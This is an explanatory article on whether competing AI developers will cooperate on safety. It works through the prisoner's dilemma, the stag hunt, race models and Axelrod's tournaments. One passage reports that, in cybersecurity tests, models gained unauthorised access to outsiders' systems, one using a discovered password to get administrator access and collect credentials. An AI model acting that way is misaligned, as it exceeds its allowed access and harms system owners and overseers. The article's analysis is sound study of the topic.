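# Will competing AI developers cooperate on safety? Game theory, the evolution of cooperation and the record of rival firms

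## What AI developers could cooperate on, and the games used to describe it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete for customers, researchers, computing power and investors, but a disaster that one of them caused could harm them all. They therefore have some reason to cooperate on safety by telling each other about dangers, following common standards and perhaps slowing down together. Whether they will is partly a question for game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Economists, biologists and philosophers have used it since the 1950s to study when self-interested parties cooperate.

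### The developers and their stakes

In December 2026 the main American developers are Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Llama) and SpaceXAI (Grok), formerly xAI, which Elon Musk heads. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, counts all of these except Meta as the four biggest. They also compete with Chinese developers, and opponents of any American slowdown usually point to China first.

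The developers' positions differ a good deal. Pejic (2026) reports in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that Anthropic's stock market debut and an accompanying private placement raised $107 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, against $10 billion for OpenAI. Pejic argues that the contest has narrowed to Anthropic and Google, because money buys the computing power needed to build better models. If that is right, a developer that gets ahead tends to get further ahead. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic has told investors its success depends in large part on building the best frontier models.

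The value of being first is uncertain. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that a leader can keep its methods secret, make it costly for customers to switch, and secure scarce chips, data and talent before its rivals. They also concede that latecomers in many industries have done better than pioneers, partly by using the pioneers' research. An AI race may also have no end point. Companies may compete to stay ahead for as long as they exist, which gives them time to react to one another.

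The losses from a disaster would spread more evenly than the gains from a lead. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that "a significant safety incident involving any frontier AI" could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation down on the company, even if its own models did no harm (quoted in Ortutay 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). It also said that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Lawyers write such passages to protect a company from later claims, so the passages show what management thinks is possible but not how likely it is.

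Economists who model the AI race assume an extreme form of shared loss. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a catastrophe at any developer destroys every developer's stake, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a disaster permanently ends the profits of both its firms. These assumptions fit the worst cases, but a smaller accident might benefit rivals, since customers who leave the firm at fault may go to them.

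### Three levels of cooperation

Firms can cooperate on safety while still competing. Askell and colleagues say that a developer "cooperates" if it maintains some acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and "defects" if it lets that level drop. The possible forms of cooperation fall into three levels, each of which requires the firm to give up more than the one before.

Of the ways developers could cooperate, sharing safety information requires them to give up the least. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, Mills reported, a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access, then collected further credentials. A rival that runs similar tests can now look for the same fault in its own set-up, and Anthropic loses little beyond some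 embarrassment. Securities law pushed Anthropic to disclose this, but a developer could share such information voluntarily.

Keeping shared safety standards takes more resources, because tests and audits require staff, computing power and time. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord sets no penalties and, as Gan points out, leaves each developer free to move as fast as it likes.

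Jointly limiting the speed of development requires the greatest sacrifice, because a firm that slows down risks losing its place in the race. The closest example came on 12 September 2026, when leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI endorsed "pacing", which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up.

### The prisoner's dilemma

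In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to them, and payoffs. A payoff is a number representing how good an outcome is for a player, by that player's own standards. It can reflect profit and anything else the player cares about.

The most famous game is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher usually get the credit for discovering it, at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) retells it. A prosecutor holds two robbers in separate cells and offers each the same deal. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confesses goes free and the other serves a long sentence. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but if both confess, both serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

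Here the players are two AI developers, Firm A and Firm B. Each can be careful, which slows it down, or race. The first number in each pair is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call these four numbers the temptation to defect alone (T = 5), the reward for mutual cooperation (R = 3), the punishment for mutual defection (P = 1) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (S = 0). Any numbers with T > R > P > S make a prisoner's dilemma.

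If firm B is careful, firm A gets 5 by racing and 3 by being careful. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by being careful. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does. The same is true for B, so both race and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had been careful. Mutual racing is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing alone. Promises to be careful do not help, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still gets more by racing.

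### The stag hunt

The dilemma depends on temptation being worth more than mutual restraint, and a large enough shared disaster could reverse that. Suppose that racing, whether by one firm or by both, brings each firm an expected loss of 3. Subtracting 3 from every cell in which anyone races gives a different game:

| | Firm B is careful | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A is careful | 3, 3 | −3, 2 |
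| Firm A races | 2, −3 | −2, −2 |

If B is careful, A now does best to be careful too (a payoff of 3 rather than 2). If B races, A still does best to race (−2 rather than −3). Neither choice is dominant, and the game has two Nash equilibria, both firms careful and both racing. This game is called a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Skyrms (2004) describes it in *The Stag Hunt* as a tension between risk and mutual benefit, and so as a question of trust.

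If A thinks B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* − 3(1 − *p*) from being careful and 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Being careful is better for A when *p* is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

This result depends on a single racer causing the whole loss. Suppose instead that each firm that races lowers both firms' payoffs by 1.5. A lone racer then gets 3.5, more than the 3 from mutual care, and the other firm gets −1.5, more than the −2 it would get by racing too. Each firm would like to race while the other holds back. Askell and colleagues note that more trust weakens the incentive to cooperate in games of this type, because the surer a firm is of its rival's restraint, the more safely it can exploit that restraint. Knowing that a disaster would hurt everyone is therefore not enough to tell which game the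 developers are in, because that depends on how much each additional racer adds to the danger.

### What repetition changes

Developers choose whether to cooperate each time they build a new model, so a firm can respond to what a rival did before. Suppose two firms play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each follows a rule that game theorists call GRIM, which is to cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever.

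Let *w* be the weight a firm puts on the next round compared with this one. It is lower if the firm is impatient, or if it thinks the game may soon end. Cooperating for ever is worth R + *w*R + *w*²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − *w*). Defecting brings T once and P in every later round, or T + *w*P/(1 − *w*). Cooperation is at least as good when

*w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

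At 0.5, cooperating and defecting are both worth 6. At 0.9, cooperating is worth 30 and defecting 14. Rules less harsh than GRIM can also support cooperation. One is tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move.

Repetition does not guarantee cooperation, however, because constant defection by both firms is still an equilibrium. If *w* = 0.75 and each firm chooses once between GRIM and constant defection, two GRIM players get 12 each and two constant defectors get 4 each. When a GRIM player meets a constant defector, the defector gets 8 and the GRIM player 3. The choice is then a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues suggest repeated dilemmas often are. Trust now matters, but a firm does not need much of it. With these payoffs, GRIM is the better choice if the firm puts the chance of its rival playing GRIM above one in five.

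The argument fails if the players know which round is last. Nobody can punish a defection in the final round, so both players defect in it. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Eric Rasmusen's textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* calls this the "perverse unimportance of repetition". But when Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, the pair did not settle into constant defection. The mathematician John Nash commented that one could not expect people to reason backwards through a game that long.

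A last round is a practical worry for AI. If a developer expects its next system to put it far beyond its rivals' reach, it has little reason to fear their retaliation, and *w* falls towards zero. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would bring AI development closer to a game played once. The threshold of 0.5 also assumes that each firm sees a defection one round after it happens, which is optimistic when much of the work is done in private.

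### Public goods and the hazard externality

With more than two firms, part of the problem is who pays for safety. A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it, and a published safety technique is close to being one. Suppose five developers each have 10 units to spend, and whatever they put into common safety research triples in value and benefits all five equally. If all contribute, each ends with 30; if none do, each keeps 10. But a firm that free rides, holding back while the other four contribute, ends with 34 (its own 10 plus a fifth of 120). Disaster risk has the same structure in reverse, because part of the risk a firm adds falls on others. Gan calls this part, which the firm therefore ignores, a hazard externality. If three developers have equal stakes, each counts only a third of the loss that its extra speed could cause the three of them. A purely profit-seeking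 firm also ignores harm to the public, except what comes back to it through lawsuits, regulation or lost sales. Lawsuits will not make the firm count all of this harm if it is too big for any firm or insurer to pay for.

### Five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues derive five factors from a table like the ones above. Each factor makes cooperation more attractive to a firm, and together they form a checklist for comparing real cases. Most of the examples here come from OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a short companion to their paper.

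- High trust: each firm thinks it likely that the others will cooperate (a higher *p*), for instance because they publish what they spend on safety.
- Shared upside: mutual cooperation is worth a lot to each firm (a higher R), as when fraud and risk staff from different companies meet to compare methods and all go home better at their jobs.
- Low exposure: a firm that cooperates alone loses little (a higher S). Electronics makers who gave up lead solder to meet European Union rules had little to fear from a maker who refused, because the refuser could not sell there.
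- Low advantage: a firm that defects alone gains little (a lower T), much as a manufacturer gains nothing from a USB plug that fits no one else's sockets.
- Shared downside: mutual defection is bad for everyone (a lower P). After the Three Mile Island accident, American nuclear operators set up and paid for a body to inspect their own plants.

In the repeated game, cutting the temptation payoff from 5 to 4 lowers the weight firms must place on the future for cooperation to hold from 0.5 to about 0.33. Cutting the payoff from mutual racing from 1 to 0.5 lowers it only to about 0.44. The sucker's payoff, which a firm gets when it cooperates and its rival does not, has no effect on this threshold. It matters when a firm doubts its rival, so exposure to that outcome does most damage where trust is already low.

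Real developers will not fit the table neatly, because they can be careful to different degrees, cut corners without meaning to, and disagree about whether a rival has kept an agreement. Askell and colleagues acknowledge all three difficulties.

### Firms' incentives and people's motives

So far the firm has been a single player that wants profit. Askell and colleagues adopt that assumption as a worst case and say they do not believe it. Many of the people who run companies, work in them and invest in them care how the products affect others. If that concern influences the firm's decisions, it changes the firm's payoffs. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint becomes easier to sustain in their model if firms count any of society's losses as their own.

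A firm full of people worried about safety may still race if they expect other firms to race anyway. The researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning, reported in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), that the leading developers were "gambling with our lives". Coxon also described Anthropic's safety work as sincere, but hard to protect while competitors are moving, according to the news site The State of AI.

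Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a firm is acting out of concern for safety or commercial interest. Berkowitz reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September 2026 that the company would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI may also have had a commercial reason. Its latest quarterly operating loss was 24 times Anthropic's, according to Pejic's figures, so its shares might have sold badly. A rival deciding how far to trust OpenAI would want to know which reason weighed more, because a firm that holds back only while that serves its commercial interest will stop when it no longer does.

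## Models of a single race in which firms choose between speed and safety

The payoff tables so far used numbers chosen for illustration. Several economists and philosophers have built models of the race that derive the payoffs from how much speed a firm gains by cutting safety and how much danger this adds.

### Safety traded for speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early model that many later papers cite. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

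A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. For a firm that cares only about profit, *e* would be close to 1 if the winner took the whole market and lower if runners-up could still do well.

Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, because nobody knew how hard it was to build such an AI. All the teams then choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se* to the team, because with probability *s* the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the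 cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, and this costs it ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if μ is at least *en*. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*). With μ = 1 and *e* = 1, that is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity makes the two-team race completely safe and lowers the risk with five teams to 60%. When μ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and cutting corners is the only way to get ahead, so teams take no precautions at all, even though a disaster would hurt every one of them.

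If each team knows its own capability *x* but not its rivals', it chooses *s* = *x*/*k*, up to a maximum of 1, where *k* = *en* − *e* + 1, so weak teams take the most risk. The chance of disaster is 1 − *n*μ/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ is below *k*, and *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead Δ over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the runner-up would have to drop its safety to *s* − Δ. It gains from doing so only if *s* − Δ is more than *s*(1 − *e*), which is what it gets by letting the leader win. The leader can therefore set its safety as high as Δ/*e*, again up to 1, without being overtaken. The chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ is below *e*. Otherwise it is that amount plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ).

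With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows any team's capability, cutting safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many rivals it has. But a team with many rivals has less to lose from the cut, because the added danger matters to it only if it wins, which is less likely. More teams can reduce the danger when each knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. At μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because the best of five teams is rarely weak enough to cut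 safety.

Knowledge raises the risk because it lets teams work out when cutting corners is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety for a chance of winning, and a leader that knows its rival is close behind has to do the same to stay in front. Teams without this knowledge cannot tell whether they are in either position. Full knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and μ is small.

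In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) traced the apparent harm of public knowledge to the extreme assumption that even the smallest lead in score guarantees a win. They found that when the leader wins only with some probability, public knowledge is often safer than private knowledge. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the danger from those who learn that they are close. They also found that the race becomes more dangerous when the losers' systems can cause harm, because losers tend to be the weak teams that cut safety most and each team can free ride on the others' precautions.

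The information in these models concerns who is ahead. Publishing a safety technique reveals little about that, so the models give developers no reason to keep the technique secret. For capability research, Gan considers an ideal form of open source in which every developer releases its findings immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, and developers slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. Real releases are late and incomplete, as Gan notes, and foreign rivals can read them too.

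### When the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Armstrong's teams can choose how careful to be, but they cannot stay out of the race. Once they can, the question is whether racing is still the dominant strategy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between countries, and then argue that its payoffs are wrong. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that at least matches people across all cognitive tasks.)

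An essay by a philosophy teacher, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, shows how the answer depends on the chance of disaster. Take two evenly matched firms. Winning is worth W, losing −W and a disaster −D to both, and if neither races both get 0. Whichever firm builds the AI loses control of it with probability *q*. The expected payoffs are:

- racing alone: (1 − *q*)W − *q*D
- both holding back: 0
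- both racing: −*q*D, because each firm is as likely to win as to lose
- holding back alone: −(1 − *q*)W − *q*D

If the rival races, racing is better than holding back by (1 − *q*)W, which is positive for any *q* below 1. If the rival holds back, racing is better only when (1 − *q*)W is more than *q*D, which means

*q* < W/(W + D).

Below this threshold racing is dominant and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Above it, each firm prefers to hold back if the other does, and the game is a stag hunt. With W = 1 and D = 9 the threshold is 10%, and the two sides of it look like this:

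| | *q* = 5% | *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Racing alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both holding back | 0 | 0 |
| Both racing | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Holding back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

If its rival holds back, a firm gains 0.50 by racing at 5% but loses 1.00 at 20%, so at 20% neither firm has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. The threshold does not depend on how bad losing is, so even a strong fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

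The essay notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Elon Musk have both put the risk of AI takeover at 10% or more. Whether a risk that high makes their race a stag hunt depends on the ratio of D to W, which nobody has measured. If a disaster is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It may be higher for a firm that cares only about its own value, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If winning would make the firm five times as valuable and a disaster would wipe it out, W is 4, D is 1 and the threshold is 80%. The same race can therefore be a dilemma for the company and a stag hunt for the people who run it, who could lose their lives as well as their shares. A reader of the essay pointed out that some of those people may also hope that advanced AI will greatly extend their lives, which would raise W for them.

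RAND researchers found a similar division in a model of two countries. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), each country either develops AGI at a baseline pace or accelerates by spending less on reducing risk. The first to develop AGI receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. Two countries that make the same choice are equally likely to come first, but a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates comes first with probability *x*, which is less than one half.

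A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(A − B) > *c*.

With A = 10, B = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the left side is 2. If *c* is 1, accelerating is dominant. If *c* is 3, a country gets 6 when both keep to the baseline and 5 by accelerating alone, so restraint is stable once both have chosen it. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival is already accelerating loses *c* either way and gets 3 by accelerating too, but only 1 by keeping to the baseline.

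Abraham and colleagues also model a race in which AGI takes several rounds to arrive and the countries earn money from lesser AI in the meantime. If careful development earns more in those rounds than accelerating alone would, two countries that fix their strategies at the start can sustain restraint even where the single-round game is a dilemma. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round. Companies would have a similar incentive if customers paid more for reliable products, since care would then be rewarded well before anyone won the race.

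Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the prize is smaller than supporters of racing assume, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest. They also think the danger is greater, because racing leaves too little time for safety research and could provoke a preventive war. They acknowledge that supporters have an answer to the point about safety research. Researchers may need very capable models to learn how to make such models safe, and if so, slowing down would delay safety research too.

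Both the essay and the RAND model assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. That is reasonable if the first powerful AI determines the outcome, but less so if several firms' systems can each go wrong. Suppose W = 1 and D = 9 as before, but the chance of disaster is 5% with one racer and 20% with two. Racing alone is then worth 0.50, holding back alone −1.40 and mutual racing −1.80. As in the earlier example of racers who each add to the danger, each firm would like to race while the other holds back. Game theorists call this chicken, and a firm can gain by convincing its rival that it will never stop.

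### Disagreement and assurance

Now suppose the firms disagree about *q*, with firm A putting the risk at 5% and firm B at 20%, while W = 1 and D = 9 for both. Racing is dominant for A. Firm B would hold back if A did, but it can work out that A will race, and then it prefers racing (−1.80) to holding back alone (−2.60). Both race, although by its own estimate each would be better off if both held back. One optimistic firm is enough to make a cautious one race, and the more firms there are, the more likely it is that at least one is optimistic.

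Evidence of danger therefore helps cooperation most when it persuades the firm that worries least. Even then, the firms may not cooperate if they misjudge each other's beliefs. If both privately put the risk at 20% but each believes the other puts it at 5%, each expects the other to race and so races too. Abraham and colleagues assume that firms share an assessment of the risks, and note that differing perceptions could change their results. They conclude that rivals need ways to share information about the danger as well as ways to check on each other.

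A stag hunt still needs assurance when everyone agrees on the risk, because holding back alone is the worst outcome in the table. If a firm thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, it does better to hold back too when

*p* > (1 − *q*)W/(*q*D).

With W = 1 and D = 9, a firm that puts the risk at 11% will hold back only if it is about 90% sure that its rival will too. At a risk of 20% it has to be 44% sure, and at 50% only 11% sure. Crossing the threshold between the two games therefore changes little at first, because a firm just above it must still be almost certain that its rival will hold back.

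Making a loss worse does not change the threshold, but it does mean a firm must be surer that its rival will keep an agreement. If losing is worth −3 instead of −1 and the risk is 20%, the firm has to be 62% sure instead of 44%. How terrible it would be to lose to a particular rival is therefore a reason to demand more proof that the rival will keep an agreement, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible. The essay treats verification and assurance as the hard part of an agreement. Punishment is less important, because a firm that trusts its rival has nothing to gain by cheating.

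### More firms, and racing at an expected loss

In the 20% column, even racing alone has a negative expected value, yet two firms that distrust each other both race. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds the same behaviour in a model with more firms. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of disaster but slows the firm down. When the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in disaster.

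They also identify a critical market size above which the firms' expected payoff from reaching AGI turns from positive to negative, yet the firms still race. Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), the University of Chicago school where two of the three economists work, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". At *q* = 20% in the table's terms, winning the race is worth −1.00 to a firm and losing it to a rival is worth −2.60, so a firm prefers to win if somebody is going to build the AI anyway.

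*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which even a very large catastrophe deters no one, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out of the condition that determines when to deploy. But in the two-firm game above, the size of the loss, D, determines whether restraint is possible. The results differ because holding back has different effects in the two models. If a rival will build the AI regardless, the firm faces the disaster risk either way and can ignore it when deciding whether to build. If the rival would hold back too, the firm's own restraint removes the risk.

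Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the chance of doom reverses at the critical market size. According to the Harris School's account, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because the firms spend some of them on it. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce safety in an industry with few firms and improve it in one with many. The Harris School also reports that if one firm credibly commits to going slower, its competitors slow down too, which can leave every firm better off.

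Gan's results are less encouraging about what one firm can do. When one developer in that model adopts the pace that all would have chosen jointly, its rivals slow only part of the way. Gan also estimates how much of the racing comes from the contest for first place and how much from the hazard externality. In the main example, three developers get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research, they would take 69 months and the risk would be about 4%. Removing the contest before the externality closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Averaged over both orders of removal, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap, or 44% if the starting risk is 25% instead of 75%.

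These figures come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. They suggest that much of the pressure to race would remain even if developers had to pay for the harm they cause, because each would still want to come first. Safety research also does not make up for speed in the model. Even if every developer put a quarter of its computing power into safety research, the risk in the main example would fall only from 75% to about 54%.

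### Waiting for a rival to go first

All of these models reward speed, but a firm can also gain by letting a rival release a new kind of system first and watching the result. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms, each with a possibly unsafe AI product. A firm can deploy its product in the first of two periods, or test it privately and decide in the second whether to deploy. Deployment reveals whether a product is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one. The first firm to market keeps more than half the customers if its rival joins later. The two products are likely to share faults because developers build them in similar ways.

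For an example, let a safe product earn a lone seller 1 per period, let an unsafe one cost it 5 in liability, and put the chance that the products are unsafe at 20%. Deploying without further knowledge then loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.8 − 1). Suppose also that the products are either both safe or both unsafe, and that both periods count equally. The formulas of Choi and colleagues give each firm these payoffs:

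| First mover's later market share | Deploy alone | Both wait | Both deploy | Wait alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, perfect tests | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| 65%, perfect tests | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 60%, perfect tests | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 60%, tests that miss a quarter of unsafe products | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.32 |

If the first mover gets an 80% share, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and both firms deploy too early. At 65%, it is a stag hunt, and both may still deploy early, which Choi and colleagues attribute to a fear of missing out. At 60%, waiting is best whatever the rival does, so the firms need no agreement to be careful. Changing the first mover's share can therefore change which game the firms are in, even when the danger stays the same.

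In the last row, private testing is less reliable, so a firm learns more by watching its rival's customers than by testing alone. If one firm deploys, the other prefers to wait, but each would rather deploy first than have both wait. One firm ends up deploying, and the other free rides on the result. When the products are likely to be unsafe and private tests are poor, both firms may wait even though their combined profits would be higher if they deployed.

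The firms in the model keep their test results private, but if they pooled them, each might learn about a common fault before the public did. Watching a rival go first also helps only if a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further damage. That is plausible for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but it does not hold for a system that escapes its developer's control. In that case, the firm that waited would suffer the same disaster as the firm that went first.

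## Axelrod's tournaments and cooperation among egoists

Most of these models cover a single race. In a repeated game, a firm can answer a rival's restraint with its own, and stop if the rival does. Biologists call this direct reciprocity, an idea they developed to explain why an animal would help an unrelated one to its own detriment.

In an influential paper, *The Evolution of Reciprocal Altruism*, Trivers (1971) argued that an animal that makes a small sacrifice to help another, and later gets valuable help back, does better than one that never helps, as long as helpers stop helping cheats. Trivers applied this to animals that clean parasites off others, to birds' warning cries and to people, and suggested that gratitude, trust, suspicion and guilt evolved partly to regulate such exchanges. Stevens and Duque (2016) describe a later experiment with flycatchers, small birds that attack owls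 near their nests. Of 32 pairs, 30 went to help neighbours who had helped them before, two stayed at the nest, and none helped neighbours who had earlier refused. *Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't explain much* (Northcott and Alexandrova, 2015) quotes biologists who say that cases in which the payoffs are known to form a prisoner's dilemma are much rarer.

The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton modelled reciprocity using game theory in a 1981 paper in *Science*. They argued that reciprocity needs neither foresight nor a brain, because even bacteria can respond to what their neighbours do and pass the response on to their descendants. They developed the theory from two computer tournaments that Axelrod had run.

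### The tournaments

In *The Evolution of Cooperation*, Axelrod (1984) describes inviting game theorists to write programs to play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. He received fourteen entries. Each program played every other, a copy of itself and a program that chose at random. A game lasted 200 rounds, with the payoffs used earlier (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0), so two programs that always cooperated got 600 points each and two that always defected got 200 each.

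Tit for tat, submitted by Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto, won with an average of 504 points. It was the simplest program in the contest. The top eight programs were all "nice", Axelrod's word for a strategy that is never the first to defect (ignoring the last couple of rounds). They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the other programs scored 401. The lowest-scoring nice program played GRIM, which never cooperates again after the other player defects.

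A program called JOSS shows what went wrong for the other programs. It played tit for tat, except that one time in ten it defected after its opponent cooperated. When it did this against tit for tat, tit for tat defected in the next round, JOSS defected in the round after, and the two continued to alternate defections. A second unprovoked defection by JOSS, in round 25, led both to defect every round until the end. JOSS won the game by 241 points to 236, but each would have scored 600 if both had cooperated throughout.

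For the second tournament, Axelrod sent all contestants the first tournament's results and received 62 entries from six countries. A game now had a 0.346% chance of ending after each round, so nobody could plan for the last one. Rapoport entered tit for tat again, nobody else did, and it won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice.

More forgiving programs did worse in the second tournament than the first had suggested. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second it came 24th, partly because of a program called TESTER, which defected in the first round to test whether its opponent would retaliate. If the opponent did, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. Otherwise, TESTER soon began defecting every other round, which tit for two tats never punished. TESTER finished only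 46th because too many other programs retaliated.

Axelrod then simulated what would happen if successful strategies spread. All the programs began with equal shares of a population, and each one's share grew or shrank each generation according to its score against the current mix. By the fiftieth generation, the bottom third of the original ranking had almost vanished. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, grew for about 200 generations by exploiting weaker programs. As those died out, it declined, and by the thousandth generation it was extinct. Tit for tat led throughout and was still growing faster than any other program at the end.

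Tit for tat achieved all this without outscoring its opponent in any game, since it never defects more often than the other player does. It won on average because it got so many opponents to cooperate, which depends on who the opponents are. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving 1980s code working and ran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won 63% of the runs, and a related but more elaborate program by Otto Borufsen won 31%. The program that had originally come second fell to twelfth after they fixed a bug in its code. They found that the average program cooperated 75% of the time, which made the field unusually favourable to tit for tat. Many contestants had read about its first victory and designed their programs to cooperate with it.

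### When tit for tat can resist defectors

Suppose every firm plays tit for tat and one of them considers switching to another strategy. Axelrod calls a strategy collectively stable if no single newcomer can score more against it than its users score with each other. He proves that only two alternative strategies need checking against tit for tat, because it responds only to the previous round.

One is constant defection, which does no better than cooperating if *w* ≥ (T − R)/(T − P), the same threshold as for GRIM.

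The other challenger alternates. It defects and gets T, then cooperates while tit for tat punishes it and gets S, after which tit for tat cooperates again and the cycle restarts. This is no better than cooperating if

(T + *w*S)/(1 − *w*²) ≤ R/(1 − *w*), so *w* ≥ (T − R)/(R − S).

Tit for tat is therefore stable only if *w* is at least the larger of the two fractions. (If firms care about future rounds as much as the present one, *w* is simply the chance of another round.) With the standard payoffs the fractions are 1/2 and 2/3, so *w* must be at least 2/3. At *w* = 0.6, steady cooperation yields 7.5, constant defection 6.5 and alternation 7.8. An AI developer that alternated would cut corners on one model, accept its rivals' retaliation on the next, and then repeat the cycle. GRIM needs a *w* of only 0.5 because it never resumes cooperation after a defection, so a rival can't gain by alternating.

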